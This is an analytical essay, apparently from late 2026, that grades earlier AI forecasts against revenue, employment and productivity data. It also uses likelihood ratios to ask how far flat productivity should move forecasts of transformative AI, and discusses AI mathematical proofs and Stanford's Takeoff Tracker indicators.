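In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, called it "strikingly plausible" that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He thought that hundreds of millions of copies of this AI could then compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. *Situational Awareness* forecasts economic growth of tens of per cent a year only after that, when AI has become far more capable than people, so flat productivity in 2026 doesn't contradict the forecast.

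His economic predictions for 2026 were about the AI industry itself. He estimated that a leading company's AI revenue was doubling every six months and could reach an annual rate of $100 billion by the middle of 2026. No company reached that rate. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or about $46 billion a year. According to the critic Ed Zitron, quoted in beSpacific's *Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta to spend $1 trillion in 2027 on AI* (2026), Microsoft's AI revenue was running at $37 billion a year in the spring, and more than 70 per cent of it came from OpenAI.

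*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates revenue as far behind the forecast. It cites a March evaluation, Jamie Harris's *How did Leo do* (2026), which put the most generous total at about $60 billion. Revenue has since risen a great deal. If revenue doubles every six months, a company with half the predicted revenue is only six months late. Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion at the end of October, so Aschenbrenner was too early by at least four months, but not by years.

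He underestimated investment, expecting the world to invest roughly $500 billion in AI in 2026, while Goldman Sachs's baseline estimate is $765 billion. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology firms made $380 billion in capital investments in 2025 and should make about twice as much in 2026. This spending reflects what the firms expect from AI and doesn't measure what it has already done for their customers. Wachter and Wachter warn that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in proportion to their investments.

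### *AI 2027* and its forecasts for 2026

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues told a month-by-month story about an imaginary company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. They chose 2027 because it was the most likely year in their forecasts, though their median dates were somewhat later. The story includes several numbers for 2026, and a later review by the group behind it adds more.

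| Forecast for the leading AI company in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Revenue of $35 billion for the year | Anthropic earned $33.4 billion by the end of September and passed $35 billion in October |
| Annualised revenue of $55 billion | Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October |
| A valuation of $2.5 trillion | Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion earlier in the year, and its shares have risen since it went public |
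| AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast | Cotra estimates two to three times at Anthropic |

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) found that progress on the measurable predictions had gone at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Revenue was a little ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion, but valuations and the speed-up of research were behind. Revenue and the speed-up are now both ahead of the scenario. In a separate survey about 2025, other forecasters underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

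In *AI 2027*, the stock market also rises by 30 per cent during 2026, and the job market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil" by the end of the year. The jobs forecast has some support. *Employment Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records to show that employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20 per cent between late 2022 and September 2025. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the decline had spread to workers aged 31 to 34, whose numbers were shrinking by 1.7 per cent a year, while the number aged 35 to 40 was still growing by 2 per cent.

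This is weaker evidence of foresight than the revenue figures, because part of the fall came before the forecast and nobody has defined how bad a job market must be to count as turmoil. AI may not be the main cause either. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites Danish research that found a similar decline among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted generative AI.

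The scenario gives no figure for productivity or GDP in 2026, but its revenue figures imply that AI's effect would have been too small to detect in a single year. If OpenBrain earned its $35 billion and the rest of the industry earned twice that, the total would be $105 billion. Even if all that money came from American customers and produced twice its value in extra output, US GDP would be only about 0.7 per cent higher, so economists would have reported a null result even if 2026 had followed the scenario exactly.

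In the AI 2027 scenario, AI speeds up research inside the company OpenBrain months before it changes the wider economy. In January 2027, OpenBrain has a model that triples the pace of its research on algorithms, and it keeps the model private. By March it has fully automated coding. In May, officials in Washington are relieved that OpenBrain has no plans to release its best models, which gives them "some breathing room before any job loss". In July, the company starts selling a cheap AI that outperforms its typical employee, and firms almost stop hiring programmers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the "AI 2027 worldview" in the same order, with automated AI research leading to a surge in capabilities.

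### Why the dates moved

The *AI 2027* forecasters have changed their dates several times. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029 and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Later that year, in his debate with Erdil, Kokotajlo leaned towards 2027 even for fully automated AI research.

Other forecasters also moved their dates later during 2025. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected arrival of strong AGI slipped from July 2031 to November 2033. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) attributes the change mostly to technical disappointments. Training on mathematics and code had not made models much better at messier work such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds of the improvement in models trained to reason seems to have come from giving them longer to think, and it was too expensive to keep increasing that time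 at the same rate. The *AI 2027* group's first forecasting model had also ignored that improvements get harder to find, and correcting this added one to two years.

But Wiblin also mentions the growing gap between AI's abilities in demonstrations and its small effect on most workplaces. He quotes Patel's remark that models were becoming "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". So some people with short timelines treated AI's limited usefulness as evidence against their view, even though they had never forecast a productivity figure. They were judging whether models could do real jobs, which they could see without waiting for national statistics.

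### Amodei on jobs and Anthropic on revenue

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in January 2025 that a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two to three years. Later that year he suggested that AI could push overall unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within five years.

Amodei's unemployment forecast is a definite claim about an official statistic, but its deadline is 2030. Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR, 2026) finds no "AI jobs apocalypse" in aggregate data so far. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, and AI may be part of the reason. The 2026 figures can't refute the forecast, because Amodei did not say how quickly unemployment would rise before 2030. But for the forecast to be correct, most of the rise has to happen in the next four years.

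Anthropic's revenue projection was much too low. In early 2026, Metatrends' *Supersonic Tsunami* reported that the company projected up to $70 billion of revenue by 2028. At the rate it was earning in October 2026, it would pass that amount in 2027. Companies have reasons to give investors figures they can beat, but this was supposed to be the top of Anthropic's range, so its head and staff seem to have underestimated how fast revenue would grow.

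### A scenario that did name productivity

Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published a scenario in February 2026 that included the kind of prediction sceptics are looking for. According to Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026), by late 2026 productivity would reach levels not seen since the 1950s and nominal GDP would grow at a mid-to-high single-digit rate. In the rest of the scenario, displaced office workers take lower-paid jobs, a recession begins by mid-2027 and unemployment passes 10 per cent in 2028 (Euronews, 2026).

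The productivity figure was wrong. Output per hour grew by only 2.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter, less than in 2024. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter after adjusting for inflation, so the unadjusted rate was probably in Citrini's range, at least for that quarter. The firm presented the scenario as a thought experiment, so the productivity error is weak evidence of how good its forecasts are. The scenario is more useful as an example of a testable claim.

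### Christiano's slow-takeoff test

Some people who take explosive growth seriously expect to see signs of it in the economy first. In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed a way to distinguish slow from fast "takeoff", a common term for the arrival of very powerful AI. In a slow takeoff, there is a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Christiano expected a slow takeoff.

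"Slow" is misleading here, because doubling world output in four years takes average growth of 19 per cent a year. Output has recently grown by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling, at about 9 per cent a year, before the first two-year doubling.

Under the test, a flat 2026 makes some short timelines much harder to believe. The table assumes that world output grew by 3 per cent a year up to the end of 2026.

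| First year in which output doubles | Growth needed first for a slow takeoff |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 83% in 2027 |
| 2029 | 37% a year in 2027 and 2028 |
| 2030 | 25% a year from 2027 to 2029 |
| 2031 | 19% a year from 2027 to 2030 |

Someone who expects a slow takeoff should therefore almost rule out a one-year doubling in 2028. Growth of 83 per cent in 2027 would technically meet the test, but Christiano had a more gradual build-up in mind. A one-year doubling in 2031 or later remains possible, though output would have to start growing much faster very soon.

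Even on this view, AI could become transformative without warning. Open Philanthropy's growth test for transformative AI was 20 to 30 per cent a year, and an economy that doubles in four years is already growing at about 20 per cent a year. Christiano's test requires a four-year doubling before even faster growth, but growth could still reach 20 per cent quite suddenly.

Traders on Manifold, a prediction market, seem to expect some visible change. *AI Employment Futures*, a personal page that collects such forecasts, lists a 44 per cent chance that AI will visibly break the trend in US unemployment or GDP by 2028, and a 50 per cent chance of AGI before 2029. Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, posed the question about unemployment and GDP. The two probabilities are close, which suggests that many traders expect AGI and its economic effects at about the same time, but the market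 doesn't show whether the same people hold both beliefs.

### Growth forecasts from 0.07 to 30 points

Direct forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of several hundred. Cunningham collected 14 estimates, published between March 2023 and September 2025, of how much AI will add to annual growth. They range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to 30 points in Epoch AI's GATE model. Half of the estimates are below about 0.7 points, using the midpoint where a forecaster gave a range.

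Twelve of the 14 forecasts are below 3 points, and the other two are 18 and 30. Those two both come from models in which AI eventually automates nearly all work. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who forecast the 18, assume that this takes 20 years. Most of the lower forecasts, including Acemoglu's, start from the tasks that AI can already help with. The gap therefore comes mainly from different assumptions about what future AI will be able to do.

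Few of these forecasts give a figure for 2026. Goldman Sachs expected 1.5 points a year for a decade, but only after widespread adoption, and noted that earlier productivity booms began about 20 years after the original breakthrough. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that AI's contribution will peak at 0.2 points in 2032. The data come closest to contradicting a 2023 forecast by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek, which Cunningham records as 2.8 points. If AI had added that much every year from 2023, the increase would be visible in the statistics. But they expected the gains to build up over 10 to 20 years, so most could still be to come.

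In May, Shenk (2026) wrote in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* that the sceptics were "winning on points", because fewer than a tenth of firms in most sectors used AI and the wage gaps between occupations were not closing. But people who predict explosive growth, Shenk added, "are not making a claim about 2026", so these figures neither count against their predictions nor support them.

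Acemoglu made a riskier prediction. An effect of 0.07 points is too small to detect, so the data will never confirm his exact number, but a contribution of 3 points a year would have refuted it, and that didn't happen. His success is limited because the data would also be consistent with an effect more than twenty times as large as he predicted.

### Economists who expect modest growth either way

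Karger and colleagues' survey had separate questions about AI's progress and its economic effects. Participants between October 2025 and February 2026 included 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 people with excellent forecasting records and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

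The researchers described three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, which is close to what the best models can do in December 2026. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical work, replaces any paralegal or customer service agent, and can write a prize-worthy book and negotiate the contract for it. The researchers counted an ability only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person.

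On average, the economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 per cent chance and the rapid one 14 per cent, so they thought large advances more likely than not. Yet their median forecast for US economic growth was 2.5 per cent a year. Karger and colleagues report the same median for all the other groups, including people who work at AI companies. Government and private forecasters typically expect about 2.0 per cent in the medium term and 1.7 per cent in the long run.

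When the researchers told the economists to assume rapid progress, the economists' median growth forecast rose to only about 3.5 per cent. Their reasons included slow adoption, an ageing population, shortages of power and chips, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country. They were also very unsure, with an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent for growth in 2050 under the same assumption.

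The extra growth would make the economy 25 per cent larger by 2050 than in the economists' main forecast. That is a small gain from AI that can do almost everything. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, free remote work alone could add as much, and the rapid scenario also includes robots that can work in any home or factory. The economists must therefore expect firms to leave much of AI's ability unused, or the remaining bottlenecks to be very severe.

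For someone with these beliefs, today's productivity figures are nearly useless for predicting AI progress. They expect growth of about 2.5 per cent if events go as they think likely, and 3.5 per cent if AI surpasses people at most work. A one-point rise in productivity growth takes about nine years to stand out from ordinary variation. They would expect flat productivity figures in 2026 on the way to any of the three scenarios.

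Karger and colleagues also found that experts' long-run forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Cunningham had argued the opposite. If the survey is right, many economists who predict modest growth are not sceptical about AI's abilities and can't be counted as supporters of the sceptics' inference.

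### Who had something at stake

Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast and Citrini's productivity figure are the clearest examples of forecasts that were too high. Anthropic's projection for 2028 was too low, and by a larger margin. Kokotajlo and colleagues have done best on revenue, which they consider a decent indicator of the value AI provides. That makes their picture of AI's commercial growth more credible, but it supports their prediction of a sudden acceleration in 2027 much less, because ordinary software that many firms wanted could have earned the same revenue.

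Neither Aschenbrenner nor *AI 2027* made a forecast that depended on productivity or GDP in 2026. A sceptic may fairly complain that this makes their view hard to test, but the flat figures don't prove them wrong. The figures do count against people who expected AI to add at least 3 percentage points to annual productivity growth by now, as anyone who believed in tenfold gains for ordinary workers should have done.

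More of these forecasts will soon be testable. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, GDP grows by 6 to 7 per cent in 2027. Amodei's forecast has a "country of geniuses" arriving by January 2028. If the *AI 2027* story were on schedule, a cheap AI able to do most remote work would go on sale next July, and hiring figures for programmers would show the effect within months.

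## How far a null result should move a forecast

The absence of large productivity gains by 2026 can count against forecasts of short timelines, even though the forecasters did not promise such gains. How much it counts depends on how probable gains this small are if transformative AI is close, compared with how probable they are if it isn't. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio.

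Suppose a forecaster gives transformation within five years a 20 per cent chance. She thinks small gains today would have a 70 per cent chance if it is coming and a 95 per cent chance if it isn't. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds, 200 are heading for transformation, and 140 of those have small gains today. Of the other 800, 760 do. So 140 of the 900 worlds that look like ours are heading for transformation, and her estimate should fall to about 16 per cent. The general rule is:

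new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Her old odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.95, or 0.74, so her new odds are 0.18, which is the same 16 per cent probability.

| Chance of small gains today if transformation is coming within five years | Estimate after seeing small gains |
|---|---|
| 95% | 20% |
| 70% | 16% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 30% | 7% |
| 10% | 3% |

The dispute over missing gains is almost entirely about the left-hand column. The 95 per cent figure matters much less, because nearly everyone agrees that small gains are likely if no transformation is near. Lowering it to 80 per cent only raises the 16 to 18 and the 7 to 9. People also disagree, separately, about the starting estimate. Someone who starts at 50 per cent and accepts the 70 per cent figure should end at 42 per cent.

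### What sets the disputed number

Nobody can measure how often small gains come before an AI transformation, so forecasters have to estimate it from their views about how transformation would happen. If AI companies automate their own research first, small gains today are almost certain. They are also likely if AI spreads through the broad economy and its share of the work doubles every year. But if that share grows by only 30 per cent a year, AI's effect should already be visible, and today's small gains would be surprising.

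The table shows two imaginary forecasters who both start at 20 per cent but expect different routes.

| Route to transformation within five years | Chance of small gains today | First forecaster's weight | Second forecaster's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research comes first | 95% | 40% | 10% |
| AI's share of work doubles every year | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| AI's share of work grows by 30% a year | 10% | 20% | 70% |
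| **Overall chance of small gains** | | 76% | 35% |
| **Estimate after seeing them** | | 17% | 8% |

The second forecaster, who expects gradual change, should cut her estimate by more than half. Given small gains, the gradual route's share of that estimate also drops from 70 per cent to 20, so if transformation comes within five years, she should now expect it to come with little warning.

Slow adoption also makes small gains more likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster, while discussing driverless cars, compares AI to a battery that is charging with capabilities and will discharge them into the economy more slowly.

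Slow adoption can reconcile today's small gains with a short timeline only under the automation test. Under the growth test, the same delay postpones the transformation. Moll and Imas accept both points and expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags".

Byrnes's comparison of AI with skilled immigrants lowers the number, because capable AI workers should raise output quickly. Christiano's expectation that growth will speed up in stages also lowers it.

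### Several null results with one cause

A sceptic can list many disappointing results, including flat productivity, executives who report no effect, failed pilots, little change in employment and light use by most firms. If these five were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 0.74, together they would cut a 20 per cent estimate to about 5 per cent.

These null results are not independent. If most firms use AI for only an hour or two a week, that alone would keep productivity flat, executives unimpressed and employment stable. After seeing the productivity figures, our forecaster might think a survey of executives had a 95 per cent chance of finding small gains if transformation were close and a 99 per cent chance otherwise. The survey would then lower her estimate of the chance that transformation is close only from 15.6 per cent to 15.0.

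A test that gives a model ordinary office tasks adds more evidence than surveys and pilots do, because low use can't explain a bad score. If models keep failing such tests, their weakness may be causing the low use, in which case the surveys and pilots add little to the test results.

### Positive results have to count too

A forecaster who would lower her estimate after a study finds small productivity gains must be ready to raise it if the study finds large ones. The two possible new estimates, weighted by how likely she thought each result was beforehand, must average to the old one. Otherwise she could predict whether the study would raise or lower her estimate on average, and she should have changed it already.

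With the 70 per cent figure, the overall chance of small gains was 90 per cent. Seeing small gains lowers the estimate to 16 per cent, so seeing large gains must raise it to 60 per cent. With the 30 per cent figure, small gains lower the estimate to 7 per cent and large gains raise it to 78 per cent. A sceptic who treats the absence of large gains as strong evidence must therefore raise their estimate sharply if large gains appear.

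Some sceptics would say that a productivity boom might only mean that AI was a good ordinary technology, as computers were. That is reasonable, but it weakens their use of today's figures as evidence against a transformation. Suppose large gains have a 70 per cent chance if a transformation is on the way and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. Starting from a 20 per cent estimate that a transformation is coming, large gains would raise the estimate to only about 37 per cent, and small gains would lower it to about 10 per cent.

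The same rule applies to people who expect transformation soon. If they dismissed flat productivity as uninformative, they can't treat one strong quarter, such as the third quarter of 2026, as confirmation of their forecast.

### Why the predicted date matters

A null result five years before a predicted transformation should move a forecast much less than one a year before it. The table assumes that AI's share of the work doubles every year until AI adds 14 percentage points to annual growth. A null result is a year in which productivity growth is less than 2.6 points above normal, which is about the most that ordinary variation would explain. If AI has no effect and growth varies along a bell curve, the chance of a null result is 98 per cent. Each row starts again from a forecast of 20 per cent.

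| Years before AI adds 14 points | AI's contribution that year | Chance of a null result | Estimate after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 points | 95% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.7 points | 93% | 19% |
| 3 | 1.5 points | 80% | 17% |
| 2 | 3.0 points | 37% | 9% |
| 1 | 6.3 points | 0.2% | less than 0.1% |

The 2026 figures should barely change the forecast of someone who expects this kind of transformation in 2031, but someone who expected it in 2028 should have halved their estimate. If AI research is automated first, productivity figures might stay uninformative until the last few months before the transformation.

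Sceptics can fairly complain about forecasters who move their dates. If the predicted date is always five years away, no productivity figure can count against the forecast. A forecaster can avoid this by committing to a date or by saying in advance which results would change it.

### What came after the weak results of 2025

Sceptics gained support in the summer of 2025 from METR's first trial, Project NANDA's 95 per cent figure and François Chollet's remarks on slow productivity growth. By premise 2, AI this unhelpful should have been far from anything dramatic, so a sceptic should have expected the models to improve modestly and the economy to change little.

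| | 2025 | Latest comparable figure |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on METR's experienced programmers | 19% slower | about 18% faster |
| Freelance projects the best AI system could complete | 2.5% | 41.3% |
| Anthropic's third-quarter revenue | $1.4 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth in US output per hour over the year to the third quarter | 1.9% (first estimate) | 2.4% |

The sceptic would have been right about the economy but badly wrong about the models' capabilities. That error matters more here because sceptics are using economic data to predict what AI will be able to do.

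Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts, asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, among others. The median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and a 20 per cent chance by 2030, according to AIgazine. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asked a stricter question, which also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In August 2025, its forecasters' median date was August 2035.

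OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in September 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May, the first time a language model had settled a fairly famous problem. In October, the company released 706 significant results at once.

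Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is also a Millennium problem. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day Lean's community said it had full confidence in the proof, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

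Few people expected this, even after the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. Superforecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Most forecasters underestimated AI in mathematics, not only those who reasoned from productivity. Some also expected capabilities and the economy to diverge. In October 2025, *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham 2025) noted that forecasting sites predicted rapid progress in AI but fairly flat economic figures, which is what happened in 2026. This is only one test, and transformative AI has not arrived, so the sceptics' conclusion may still be right. But weak productivity results in 2025 were a poor guide to what AI could do a year later.

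### Whether mathematics is a special case

Sceptics can answer that a mathematical proof is unlike ordinary work because a computer can check it. Suppose a model produces a correct proof once in a thousand attempts. A proof checker can reject the other 999 without using anyone's time. If a person had to spend 12 minutes checking each attempt, finding a correct proof would take 200 hours on average. No program can check whether a podcast is entertaining or a job candidate will fit in. Williams similarly argues that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

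The economist John Quiggin took the sceptical side in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), nine days after the Riemann proof. He contrasts a future in which AI takes over the economy with one in which it transforms fields such as coding and mathematics but leaves others largely unaffected. He finds the second "a bit more plausible", though he says nobody can tell for sure. If it happens, he expects investors to lose most of the money they have put into data centres.

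Whether the proof should change a forecast depends on the likelihood ratio, and a surprising result can have a ratio close to 1. Our forecaster starts at 16 per cent. If she thinks a proof in 2026 had a 10 per cent chance with transformation five years away and a 3 per cent chance otherwise, her estimate should rise to 38 per cent. If she thinks mathematical skill has little to do with other work, and puts the chances at 6 and 5 per cent, it should rise only to 18 per cent. She also shouldn't count the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs as independent evidence, because one jump in mathematical ability probably explains both.

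The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and said people had named it in advance. But in the well-known scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an already extremely powerful AI is given the hypothesis as a task. The scenario does not imply that every AI able to prove the hypothesis would be that powerful.

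The proof of the Riemann hypothesis weakens one version of the sceptics' answer. Daron Acemoglu's "easy" tasks for AI, as Shenk describes them, have an objective measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome. Proving the hypothesis had an objective measure of success but no simple link, since mathematicians had tried for 167 years to find steps that would lead to a proof. If AI can now manage without a simple link, the tasks that remain hard for it are mainly those whose results are difficult to check.

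As Patel argues, AI research is partly checkable too, so the sceptics' answer defends premise 2 for ordinary jobs better than it defends premise 4. Even for ordinary jobs the answer is incomplete, because AI also improved a lot in a year on freelance projects, which were assessed by human judges rather than a proof checker.

### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

Brynjolfsson's Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched a Takeoff Tracker in 2026 to look for signs of explosive growth in US data, and later renamed it the Transformation Tracker. It builds on a 2021 paper in which the economist William Nordhaus proposed six signs of an approaching "economic singularity" and concluded that none was near. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of the six signs and adds others, for a total of twelve series. These were the grades on 1 July 2026.

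| Grade | Series |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity (TFP) growth; labour productivity growth; capital's share of the price of electronics; the highest such share in any industry; growth in energy consumption |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing and similar equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and research capital; growth in electricity generation |
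| Strong evidence | Capital's share of national income; software and research as a share of business capital |

To grade a series, the researchers fit a trend to its history up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measure how much the series normally varies around that trend. They then simulate the values it might have taken since, assuming the trend stopped in 2010. The series counts as mild evidence of a transformation if its latest one-year average is higher than 80 per cent of the simulated values, and as strong evidence if it is higher than 95 per cent. It counts as evidence against a transformation if the average falls in the bottom 20 per cent.

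By this rule, a series with no trend and no AI effect has a one in five chance of being graded mild or strong, so we would expect about two or three of the twelve to be, but six are. However, the rule also counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence, as the researchers intended. A share that has risen by 0.2 points a year since 1997 would now be more than 3 points above its 2010 level, and might count as strong evidence even though its trend had not changed. Both series graded strong are continuing long upward trends, so they do little to distinguish an AI transformation from those existing trends.

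The twelve also overlap. Output growth and labour productivity growth share most of their data, and a boom in data centres could raise the figures for computing equipment, software and electricity together even if customers found AI disappointing.

Capital's share of the price of electronics, counted through the whole supply chain, is a more specific indicator of extreme automation. It would reach 100 per cent if machines could make more machines without human labour, and almost nothing else would push it that high. It has been flat or slightly falling. A large rise would be strong evidence of extreme automation, but the absence of one is weak evidence against it, because the share would not rise much until automation was far advanced.

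Real interest rates could give earlier warning. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so interest rates must rise to attract their savings. In May, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) graded seven series neutral, three mild and two strong. The interest rate series was neutral when the tracker began and mild by July, the only grade to change since May. Heavy borrowing to build data centres could also have raised rates. In November the lab still saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

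### Indicators that would discriminate better

A useful indicator should distinguish a coming transformation from an ordinary technology boom, and do so early. Shenk proposes tests for three of the disagreements behind growth forecasts.

Changes in pay across occupations could help show which tasks AI can learn. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses, teachers and tradespeople keep theirs, Shenk would conclude that AI was automating only the easy tasks. If pay gaps between occupations narrow as AI spreads, faster than retraining can explain, AI is probably learning the hard tasks too. But nurses are a poor test because licensing could protect their pay even from very capable AI. Recruiters would be a better test because they need no licence, and choosing the right candidate is a hard task by Acemoglu's definition.

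Shenk would test whether institutions will hold AI back by watching how fast its use grows in regulated industries such as health care. Faster growth would show that the barriers can be overcome. Slow growth could result from either strict regulation or weak models, and telling them apart would require comparing hospitals with unregulated firms that do similar paperwork.

Shenk's tests of whether AI can automate discovery are the most relevant to premise 4. They include patents per dollar of research, the time from starting a project to filing its first patent, and the success rate of clinical trials. The main test is whether research output grows with computing power instead of the number of researchers. In May Shenk saw no upturn in scientific productivity. OpenAI's 706 results in October suggest that mathematics may since have passed this test, but drug trials take years, so their success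 rate would give little warning of a transformation in 2031.

Employment data can help distinguish assistance from replacement. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses payroll records from 25,000 US firms to compare occupations by how people in them use Claude. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has done worse in occupations where people more often hand whole tasks to Claude. How often people work together with Claude makes no clear difference. This is what we would expect if AI had begun to replace workers in a few jobs, although the researchers also cite a study that attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work.

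Cunningham's favourite indicator is the cost or efficiency of particular technologies, such as the number of transistors on a chip or how far software can compress a file. Hundreds of these measures have improved steadily for decades, so if AI sped up research in a field, the change could stand out well before it affected employment or national productivity. The change would also be hard to attribute to a building boom. The main obstacle is that nobody keeps all the figures up to date. One of the largest collections, covering 53 technologies, stops in 2013.
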